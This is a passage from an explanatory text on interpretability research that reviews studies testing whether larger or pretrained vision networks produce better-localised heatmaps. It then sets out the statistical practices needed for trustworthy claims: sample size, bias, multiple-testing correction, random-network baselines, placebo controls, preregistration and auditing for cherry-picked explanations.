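Researchers can use localisation scores to test general claims about explanations, such as that they improve as models grow. One reason to expect this is that a deeper network might learn features closer to things people recognise, such as a snout or a patch of infected lung. Zimmermann and colleagues add that a larger network has more units, so fewer of them may have to respond to several unrelated things. They also point out that networks trained on more pictures make decisions more like people's.

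In the most direct test, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared heatmaps from eleven networks on three sets of images with masks.

### Eleven networks and three sets of masks

Seven of the networks started from random weights: four ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, and three DenseNets with 121, 169 and 201 layers. The ResNets have 11 to 43 million weights and the DenseNets 7 to 18 million. The other four had been pretrained on a larger collection. They were a second ResNet-50, a second DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, which have 86 and 303 million weights. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and learns how they relate to each other.

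Each image in the three datasets had one of two labels. One dataset contained 4,369 chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, another 7,390 photographs of cats and dogs, and the third 12,047 chest X-rays for detecting pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The masks covered on average 18.1% of the image for COVID-19, 29.7% for pets and 1.4% for pneumothorax.

Cedro and Chlebus trained every network three times on each dataset with different random seeds, for a total of 99 runs. After each run they drew 200 test images at random and applied five explanation methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Grad-CAM and feature permutation. Feature permutation divides the image into 196 square patches, swaps the contents of one patch among different images and measures how much the network's performance changes.

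### Dual-Polarity Precision

They scored the heatmaps by rank accuracy and by a new measure, Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP). DPP takes account of signs. Positive attributions, which count as evidence for the class, should lie on the object, and negative ones should lie elsewhere:

P_pos = positive attribution inside the mask / all positive attribution

P_neg = negative attribution outside the mask / all negative attribution

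DPP = (P_pos + P_neg) / 2

Let m be the mask's share of the image. If a method scatters positive and negative attributions at random, P_pos is m on average and P_neg is 1 − m, so DPP is 0.5 regardless of the mask's size. Grad-CAM produces no negative attributions, so its P_neg is 0 and its DPP can't exceed 0.5.

Cedro and Chlebus give the baseline for such positive-only methods as 0, but by their own formula a random positive map scores m/2, which is about 0.149 on pets, 0.091 on COVID-19 and 0.007 on pneumothorax. Grad-CAM with ViT-B/16 was therefore barely above chance on pets, at 0.155, though that score seems a clear success against a baseline of 0.

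DPP can also give a heatmap that focuses on the object the same score as random scatter. If a heatmap places 80% of its positive attribution and 80% of its negative attribution on the cat, P_pos is 0.8, P_neg is 0.2 and DPP is 0.5. This could easily happen with gradient maps, which often mix positive and negative speckles in the same area. In the study, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP scored between 0.495 and 0.504 for every network and dataset. DPP hardly distinguishes between these maps, as the researchers acknowledge, so rank accuracy is more informative here.

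### Scores beside the chance level

The table gives average rank accuracy for the smallest and largest networks in each family. The ResNets and DenseNets are the versions trained from scratch.

| Images and method | Chance | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Grad-CAM | 0.181 | 0.258 | 0.253 | 0.221 | 0.323 | 0.195 | 0.203 |
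| COVID-19, feature permutation | 0.181 | 0.345 | 0.301 | 0.336 | 0.344 | 0.302 | 0.290 |
| Pets, Grad-CAM | 0.297 | 0.368 | 0.411 | 0.383 | 0.368 | 0.313 | 0.315 |
| Pets, feature permutation | 0.297 | 0.313 | 0.309 | 0.293 | 0.317 | 0.338 | 0.323 |
| Pets, Integrated Gradients | 0.297 | 0.347 | 0.348 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.350 | 0.328 |
| Pneumothorax, Grad-CAM | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
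| Pneumothorax, Integrated Gradients | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.023 |

Most of these scores are low. Integrated Gradients with ResNet-18 put 34.7% of its top pixels on the pet, compared with 29.7% for a random ranking, which is 7% of the possible improvement over chance. The best score on pets was 45.8%, for Grad-CAM with the pretrained ResNet-50, or 23% of the possible improvement. Even this may overstate the quality of the heatmaps, because a blob in the center of the image would probably also score above 29.7%.

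Different rows of the table also support opposite conclusions. Someone who wanted to show that larger networks give better explanations could print the Grad-CAM row for pets, where ResNet-101 scores 0.411 and ResNet-18 scores 0.368. With feature permutation, the same two networks score nearly the same, 0.309 and 0.313. On the COVID-19 images, the smaller network scores clearly higher with feature permutation, 0.345 to 0.301.

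The DenseNet results contradict the ResNet results. With Grad-CAM on COVID-19, the DenseNets' scores rise at every step in size, from 0.221 to 0.285 to 0.323. On pets, they rise from 0.383 to 0.406, then fall to 0.368. Each score is an average over 600 randomly drawn images, but a researcher could still choose whichever method, dataset or pair of networks gives a convenient result.

The effect of pretraining can also be mistaken for an effect of size. With Grad-CAM on pets, the score rises from 0.368 for ResNet-18 to 0.458 for the pretrained ResNet-50. But a ResNet-50 trained from scratch scores only 0.373, so nearly all of the gain comes from pretraining.

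### Ninety tests of size

Cedro and Chlebus compared network sizes across three families, three datasets, five methods and two scores, which made 90 comparisons. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant difference between sizes in 42 of them. The largest network came first in 11 of those, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Among the ResNets and DenseNets, size never accounted for more than 5% of the variation in scores.

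The largest network came first in 11 of the 42 significant tests, which is close to what chance would produce. If size had no bearing on the order, the largest would come first in a quarter of the tests with four ResNets, a third of those with three DenseNets and half of those with two vision transformers, or about 14 of the 42. It also tied for first in a few others. These results therefore give no reason to prefer small networks for their explanations either.

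The 11 wins vary greatly in importance. Six are in DPP scores for gradient-based methods, where the networks in a family differed by at most 0.005 and all scored about 0.5. For example, ViT-L/16 scored 0.498 on COVID-19 with Integrated Gradients, while ViT-B/16 scored 0.495. With 600 images per network, a statistical test can detect a difference that small, but nobody could see it in a heatmap.

The other five wins all involve Grad-CAM. One is for the vision transformers on pneumothorax, where the score rose from 0.009 to 0.016, which is still about chance. The DenseNets on COVID-19 and the ResNets on pets account for two each, because the same improvement showed up in both rank accuracy and DPP. These results do favour larger networks, and the DenseNet gain of 0.10 is large for this study. But each improvement appears in one family on one dataset, and the other family does not show it.

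### Pretraining

Models can also be scaled up by training them on more data. Cedro and Chlebus ran 60 tests comparing pretrained networks with networks of the same size trained from scratch, and found 30 significant differences. The pretrained network did better in 15 of these, and the one trained from scratch did as well or better in the other 15.

The even split combines two different cases. The pretrained DenseNet-121 was pretrained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and its training did not converge on COVID-19 or pets. On pets its AUROC was 0.85, against 0.98 or more for all the others, so its heatmaps there are weak evidence about pretraining. ResNet-50, pretrained on more than a million ImageNet photographs, had 12 significant differences between its pretrained and scratch-trained versions. The pretrained version did better in eight, the scratch-trained one did better in three, and they tied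 once. On pets the pretrained version did better in all four. Pretraining on photographs may well help with heatmaps of photographs, but the evidence comes from a single pair of networks.

### Randomised weights and shuffled pixels

Good agreement with a mask does not show that a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. Cedro and Chlebus therefore also ran a version of the weight-randomisation test on pets, with 32 images per seed. They replaced the weights of ten randomly chosen layers and measured

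degradation = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the heatmaps before and after. A value near 1 means that the heatmap changed completely.

| Network | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | Grad-CAM | Feature permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
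| DenseNet-201 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

For ResNets and DenseNets, the larger network did better in nine of the ten comparisons. This is the most consistent trend in the study, and it concerns a property that is closer to faithfulness than location is. But the trend did not hold for vision transformers, where four of the five methods gave lower values for the larger network.

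The trend may reflect noisier maps rather than better explanations. Binder and colleagues objected that the original test rewards noisy maps, and this measure does too. If gradients become noisier as networks get deeper, degradation will rise even if the heatmaps are no more faithful. The treatment was also unequal, because ten layers are more than half of ResNet-18 but only about a tenth of ResNet-101. Noise is a less likely explanation for the effect of pretraining, which also appears with Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth.

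In a second check, the researchers shuffled the pixels of each picture and measured how much the heatmap changed. Differences between network sizes were mostly negligible or small. For both vision transformers, Grad-CAM's maps hardly changed, even though the shuffled pictures were unrecognisable. Grad-CAM was designed for networks with convolutional feature maps, and the researchers had to adapt it to transformers. The adaptation may explain its poor scores on them, so using Grad-CAM to compare a ResNet with a transformer would not be a fair test of size.

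### Easy tasks, grey pictures and tiny masks

The larger networks in this study were rarely better classifiers. On COVID-19 and pets, every network that converged had an AUROC of at least 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. On pneumothorax, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 both reached 0.86, and ViT-L/16 did worse than ViT-B/16 (0.80 against 0.83). People who expect larger models to give better explanations usually mean more capable models, but this study tests the effect of adding layers and weights, mostly without a gain in capability.

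Tasks with two answers may also be easy for a network. It can tell a cat from a dog by the face, but the mask covers the whole animal. A faithful heatmap that marks only the face will lose points because its remaining top ranks are filled more or less arbitrarily. The network might also need the coat and build if it had to distinguish dozens of breeds. The researchers also converted every image to greyscale, which suits X-rays but removes information from photographs of pets.

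The pneumothorax masks are so small that the scores are hard to interpret. An average mask has 709 pixels, about the area of a 27 × 27 square. In a ResNet or DenseNet, one cell of Grad-CAM's usual 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels, so a single cell is larger than the average mask. The gradient methods, which don't have this limitation, scored 0.030 to 0.033 with DenseNet-121. That is more than twice the chance level, but about 97% of the top pixels still missed the mask.

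Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on something outside the annotated area. As with CheXlocalize, the heatmaps could equally be wrong, and Cedro and Chlebus did not add or remove any suspected cue to find out which explanation was right. If larger networks learned to use narrower cues, their scores could fall even though the heatmaps remained faithful.

### Nine networks judged by people

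Zimmermann and colleagues instead measured whether people can predict what activates a unit. Their nine networks range from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. They also compared two architectures trained on about a million ImageNet photographs with the same two trained on 400 million pictures from the web.

More than 1,900 participants did the forced-choice task on the 84 units drawn from each network, with either photographs or feature visualisations as references. They gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

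With photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, while the networks' accuracy on ImageNet varied much more, from roughly 60% to 85%. People scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and most differences between networks were not significant. With feature visualisations, people's scores tended to be lower for more accurate networks.

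The researchers planned the study to detect differences of ten percentage points, the smallest they considered relevant in practice, so they could have missed a gain of two or three points. The nine networks differ in design and training as well as size. Cedro and Chlebus isolate size better by comparing networks within a family. The two studies used different methods, one asking people about single units and the other comparing heatmaps with masks, but neither found a consistent benefit from size.

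People understood feature visualisations much better for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture designed to cause a wrong answer. That network is no larger than the ordinary ResNet-50, so training can affect how well people understand the visualisations even if size does not.

In the networks trained on 400 million pictures, people did better on units in later layers. The correlation between depth and score was 0.39 for the ResNet and 0.64 for the transformer, compared with only 0.16 and 0.26 for the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that large datasets might make later layers easier to understand at the expense of early ones. The correlations alone do not establish that later layers became easier, because they would also rise if only the early layers had become harder.

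### A dispute about the baseline

The forced-choice task may inflate scores more for some networks than for others. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it for two of the nine networks, replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking. These should have been useless, so participants should have scored 50%. They instead scored 60.0% with ResNet-50 and 53.6% with the transformer ViT-B/32, presumably because they could rule out the query image that resembled the weakly activating references.

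In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses, since the transformer is about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. But a higher baseline also leaves less room for improvement. Dividing by the room that is left, as with localisation scores, gives

ResNet-50: (83 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.58

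ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 0.57

which is a tie. The control experiment therefore does not show that the transformer is easier to understand. It does show that a difference of three points between two networks means nothing until each has its own baseline, and the other seven networks have none.

### Evidence in favour of size

Colin and colleagues then designed tasks that didn't ask participants to choose between two images. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers and showed participants pictures that activate each feature, with heatmaps. In one task, people clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. A click scores 100 where the response is strongest and 50 where it is average. In the other task, people described the feature in words. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions are, and plausibility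 measures how similar a description is to the pictures. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Network | Clicking score | Agreement | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, ordinary labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 0.274 |
| ViT-B, ordinary labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 0.273 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 0.266 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 0.260 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 0.253 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 0.259 |

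ViT-S is a smaller version of ViT-B, so the first two rows compare sizes directly. ViT-B did better on clicking and agreement and the same on plausibility. This is the clearest result from human participants in favour of a larger network, but it comes from only one pair of networks. The sparse autoencoder also extracted twice as many features from ViT-B (7,680) as from ViT-S (3,840). A larger dictionary may divide the network's activity into more specific features, which could explain the gain.

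The last four networks are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. They are about the same size as ViT-B, but all scored lower on all three measures. Colin and colleagues also found no significant correlation between these measures and accuracy on ImageNet (−0.48 for the clicking score). With only six networks, however, a correlation would have to reach about 0.8 to be significant, so the data are compatible with either a fairly strong decline or no relation.

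The scores correlated much more strongly with how concentrated a feature's response is within the picture, with a correlation of 0.91 for clicking. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages such local features, beat its predecessor DINOv2 by almost nine points.

A measure can also favour large networks simply because they have more units. Colin and colleagues describe NetDissect, which labels units with concepts, as the first framework for comparing the interpretability of networks. It ranks networks by the number of units that match a concept. A network with 500 units scores 250 if half of them match. A network with 2,000 units scores 400 if only a fifth match, even though a randomly chosen unit in it is much less likely to match a concept.

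People's impressions are no more reliable. Participants in the description task were most confident about the features of DINOv2, at 3.68 on a scale of 5, but DINOv2 had the lowest scores for clicking and agreement.

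## What an image set must show before a trend is trusted

"Larger models give better explanations" is a claim about averages, so a few striking heatmaps can't show whether it's true. To test it, a researcher has to choose the image pool and the rule for drawing from it before anyone sees a heatmap, or the results can influence which images are included. She also needs enough images, enough models and a record of everything she tried.

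### How many images a claim needs

Suppose she draws ten images at random and the heatmaps pass some test on all ten. If the method fails on a share f of the pool, the chance of ten passes in a row is (1 − f)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

so ten passes out of ten are still compatible with a method that fails on about a quarter of all images. With 300 passes out of 300, the limit is about 1%. If she picked the ten images by how their heatmaps looked, the formula does not apply, and the method could fail on nearly everything else.

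Comparing two models usually takes more images. Some images are easy or hard for every model, so she should score both models on the same images and analyse the difference for each image. To detect an average difference δ when the individual differences have a standard deviation σ, she needs about

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ]²

images. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. If δ is 0.02 and σ is 0.2, n is 784. Halving δ to 0.01 quadruples the number to 3,136. Four images would be enough only for a difference of about 0.28.

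### Why more images do not remove bias

This formula deals with noise, the error that comes from the luck of the draw. Noise shrinks as the sample grows because lucky and unlucky draws cancel out. Bias pushes the result in the same direction every time, so it does not shrink. For an average over n images,

expected squared error = bias² + σ²/n

In the invented bus example, the heatmaps passed on 54% of all buses but on 76% of large ones. Suppose the researcher draws only large buses and presents the result as true of buses in general. With 100 images, she would report about 76%, give or take 8 points. Using 10,000 images would narrow the margin to 0.8 points, making her more certain of a figure that is still 22 points too high. A random sample of just five buses of all sizes would typically miss the true figure by about 22 points too.

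Choosing images by their results can make two equally good models look different. Suppose the differences between their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. If a researcher shows only the tenth of images that most favour model A, the average difference is 1.755 × 0.2, or about 0.35. That is more than 17 times the difference that took 784 images to detect. She could use the same pool to argue just as strongly for model B, and a larger pool would only give her more images to support either claim.

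### Dropped images and bad failures

Every image the researcher draws has to count toward the result, including those the model misclassified, and she has to weight the images if she drew them by strata. If she drops some, she can at least calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose she draws 200 images, drops 20 because "the map didn't come out", and finds that 144 of the remaining 180 pass. She would report 80%, but the true figure for the sample could be anywhere from 72%, if all the dropped images would have failed, to 82%, if they would all have passed. Readers can work out this range only if she reports how many images she dropped.

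An average can hide failures. Suppose one model's heatmaps score 0.6 on every image, while another's score 0.75 on four fifths of the images and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.6, but a doctor would want to know about the second model's failures. The researcher should therefore report the spread and a low percentile as well as the mean, and show the worst cases. Finding rare failures requires a large sample. If a type of failure affects 1% of the pool, it takes about 300 random images to have a 95% chance of including at least one example.

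A few examples can still appear in the paper. Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where an example lies in the distribution. A program could pick the images at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the score, and the caption could give each image's percentile.

### Thirty tests and a dead salmon

A researcher who compares two models on three datasets, with five heatmap methods and two scores, runs 30 tests. If the models are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level is

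1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

or 79%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0017 here and brings the overall risk back to about 5%. The price is a larger sample. Detecting the difference of 0.02 now takes about 1,590 images instead of 784. Tests on the same images are rarely independent, so the true risk without a correction may be below 79%, but the correction still works. It does require an honest count of all the tests, including the ones that never reached the paper.

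*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because it did not correct for the number of tests, a standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the people's emotions. The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration with a copy of BERT with random weights. Without a correction, some of the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

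### Controls that carry no information

A correction for multiple tests would remove that result, but some misleading results are harder to remove. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes another experiment, which used simple classifiers to predict from a layer's activations whether a review was positive. The classifiers did much better than chance at every layer of the trained BERT. But they also did well when the network had random weights, and none of the trained layers could be distinguished statistically from those of 100 randomised copies.

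The paper turns this comparison into a general test. The researcher applies the whole procedure to B networks with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a method's heatmaps have an average localisation score of 0.35 for the trained network and lower averages for all 20 random networks. Then p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network scores 0.35 or higher, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. The test needs no retraining, so it is practical even for large models.

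A low p-value shows only that training affected the score, not that a localisation score measures faithfulness. A high p-value does not show that a layer lacks the information being tested. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech instead, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. But according to the paper, the other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already in each word's representation and survives random layers.

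Experiments with people also need a control. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used "placebo" explanations. Its 796 participants saw bar charts of the features that two models supposedly used to predict Airbnb prices, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. Some participants saw bars of random numbers, so they should have chosen correctly about half the time. With one version of the data they did, at 49.5%, but with the other they chose correctly 60.2% of the time.

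Luck is an unlikely explanation, since each figure is based on roughly a thousand answers. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people chose the model with the lower displayed error, which was the right answer in five of ten comparisons in the first version and six of ten in the second. They did not test this explanation, but it fits both figures closely. The placebo scores also change how to read the other results. People who saw explanations from SHAP scored 69.5% on the second version, almost 20 points above guessing but only about nine above the placebo. For heatmaps, an edge detector serves as a similar baseline.

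### Four model sizes are four data points

The placebo experiment had hundreds of participants but only ten comparisons, and the results varied more between comparisons than between people. Recruiting another thousand people would have measured those ten comparisons more precisely without showing how people would do on others. Similarly, testing more images can make each model's result more precise, but a trend over four model sizes still has only four data points.

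One reason is that two training runs of the same design give somewhat different networks. Let τ be the standard deviation of their average scores, r the number of runs for each size, and n the number of images on which they are all tested. The standard error of the difference between two sizes is then roughly

√(2τ²/r + σ²/n)

More images reduce only the second term. If τ is 0.02 and there is one run per size, the standard error cannot fall below 0.028, however many images are used, so a true difference of 0.02 would be too small to detect reliably. Detecting it would take about 16 runs of each size, even with enough images to make the second term negligible.

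Even perfect measurements of four sizes would be weak evidence of a trend. If size has no effect, the four scores are equally likely to fall into any of 24 orders. They have a 1 in 24 chance of rising at every step and the same chance of falling at every step, so the probability of a perfect order in either direction is about 8%. A test based only on order therefore can't reach the 5% significance level with four sizes, but it can with five, where that probability is 1.7%. A straight-line correlation over four points must be at least 0.95 to reach the 5% level.

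A trend may also hold only for one family of networks if all the sizes come from that family, as with the DenseNets' rise on the COVID-19 images.

### Replication with other data and other settings

Repeating a study on another dataset checks whether the result depends on the image pool. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They cite a feature, found in chat-formatted text, that seemed to represent a language model's refusal to answer but did not generalise to ordinary web text. Repeating the study with a different score checks whether the result depends on the formula, and repeating it with newly trained networks checks whether it arose by chance in a single training run.

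The settings of the explanation method matter as well. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published software, on one small language model and one task. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, which is a set of connections inside the network that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about how the model works. Two of these statements chosen at random differed 73% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, was that many components in the early layers produce the behaviour, and the next, at 28%, was that a few in the late layers do.

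Agreeing on one setting would still leave many statements in disagreement. When Mahale held the most influential setting fixed, the statements still differed 59% of the time. Publishing one circuit with one set of defensible settings would have hidden this disagreement.

His comparison with random circuits shows how pooling can reverse a result. When circuits of all sizes were pooled, the statements from random circuits were more consistent, differing in 68% of pairs, compared with 73% for discovered circuits. Among circuits of the same size, the discovered ones were more consistent, differing in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random ones. The random group looked more consistent when pooled because large random circuits touch every component of the model and so always produce the same statement. Averaging over small and large objects, or over easy and hard classes, can mislead in the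 same way, so a study should also report each group separately.

Mahale did not calculate p-values across the settings because they formed a grid and were not independent samples. Testing thousands of settings also does not make up for using only one model and one task, and he leaves open whether the result holds for larger models.

### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. Psychologists adopted it after a large replication project in 2015, in which only 36% of the replications produced significant results, compared with 97% of the original studies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes extending it to experiments that treat AI systems as participants, and most of the paper's argument also applies to heatmaps.

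Besides the rule for drawing images, a plan for an image study would fix the explanation methods and their settings, the score, and the number of images. It would also name every model, and the paper would have to report them all. Vaccaro points out that success on all three models named in advance is much better evidence than success on three out of six. If each model has an even chance of seeming to support a false claim, all three would seem to support it 12.5% of the time, but at least three out of six would do so 66% of the time.

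Vaccaro argues, against some economists, that preregistration still has a point when an experiment takes seconds and costs a dollar, because low costs make it easier to try many versions and publish the one that worked. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Depending on the version, language models seemed to show strong anchoring, none at all or the reverse. Heatmaps take just as little time and money to recompute, so her argument is convincing here too.

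A more serious problem is that someone can run the study first and register the plan afterwards. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers must disclose their pilot tests and confirm that data collection has not begun, but they could lie. The date of the plan may also be impossible to check. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which reports four preregistered studies of a language model, acknowledges that only a private repository records when the plan was frozen. Readers can use the digital fingerprint printed in the paper to confirm that a copy of the plan is unchanged, but not to find out when it was written. A public registry with its own timestamps would let them check the date.

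Preregistration is most useful to readers when a result is surprising or unwelcome. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) was meant to support a prediction about the geometry of sparse-autoencoder features but found the opposite. Its plan is on public record, so readers can check that nobody changed the analysis to get that result. Mahale wrote two abstracts before his main run, one for each outcome.

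Researchers can still make unplanned discoveries as long as they label them. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) marks each analysis in a table as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or an afterthought whose decision rule existed before the result. But labels don't remove bias from the image pool, and a plan that specifies only large buses will produce the same 76%.

### Whether an outsider can detect cherry-picking

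Without a plan, an auditor has to work backwards from the published explanations. Hinns and colleagues give an example with real runs on census data. A provider generates ten possible explanations for each person and secretly avoids any that mention sex, relationship or marital status. The provider tells the auditor that it always picks the explanation that changes the fewest features. The explanations reported for the first ten people were all consistent with that rule, but eight of the first 100 were not.

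The earlier formula explains why the small audit failed. If 8% of cases expose the provider, a sample of ten will include none of them 43% of the time, and the auditor needs 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding one. The result also depends on the provider's stated rule. When the rule is to pick the explanation with the fewest changes, many explanations tie, and the provider can choose among them. When the provider instead claimed to pick the explanation closest to the person's actual data, ten people were enough to expose him.

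An auditor can prove that the provider broke his stated rule by finding a single better explanation, but would have to check every alternative to clear him. Rerunning his code cannot clear him either. Hinns and colleagues point out that a successful rerun confirms that the procedure can produce the result, but not that the provider ran it only once. They recommend declaring seeds in advance or combining results over several seeds.

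An auditor who has the image pool, the selection rule and the random seed can redraw the sample and recompute every heatmap. This would expose a swapped image, but not whether the researcher had tried other seeds first. She can rule that out by using a seed that nobody controls, such as the winning lottery numbers on a date after she publishes her plan.

An auditor with access to the model can also sample new images and run the method on them. If all four heatmaps in a paper look good but only 12 of 40 new ones do, the paper's figure misrepresents the method, whether or not anyone intended it to.

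### What hand-picked images are good for

These requirements apply only once someone has a claim to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements. Somebody found the photographer's tag on the horse pictures after noticing something odd in a heatmap. A random sample would have been no better for that purpose, because images don't have to be representative to raise a suspicion.

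A chosen image can also refute a universal claim. The bone X-ray with nearly identical maps from a trained and a random network is enough to disprove the claim that guided backpropagation always reveals what a network has learned, even if finding that image took a long search. It would not refute the claim that the method usually works, because that claim is about a rate. The example's label also needs checking.

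The claim has to be precise enough for an example to contradict it. Leavitt and Morcos give an example of a vague claim, that neurons selective for particular features are the "foundation" of how networks function. No observation could refute this because "foundation" is undefined. Their improved version predicts that disabling neurons that respond to curves will lower the network's accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are.

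Choosing test inputs deliberately works especially well when two explanations make the same prediction on ordinary data. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training sentences contain only male doctors and no other men. One of its neurons is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word, and it could represent either "doctor" or "male". Even a million more sentences of the same kind would not show which. A researcher could find out by testing a sentence about a female doctor and one about a male nurse, but would have to pick or write both on purpose.
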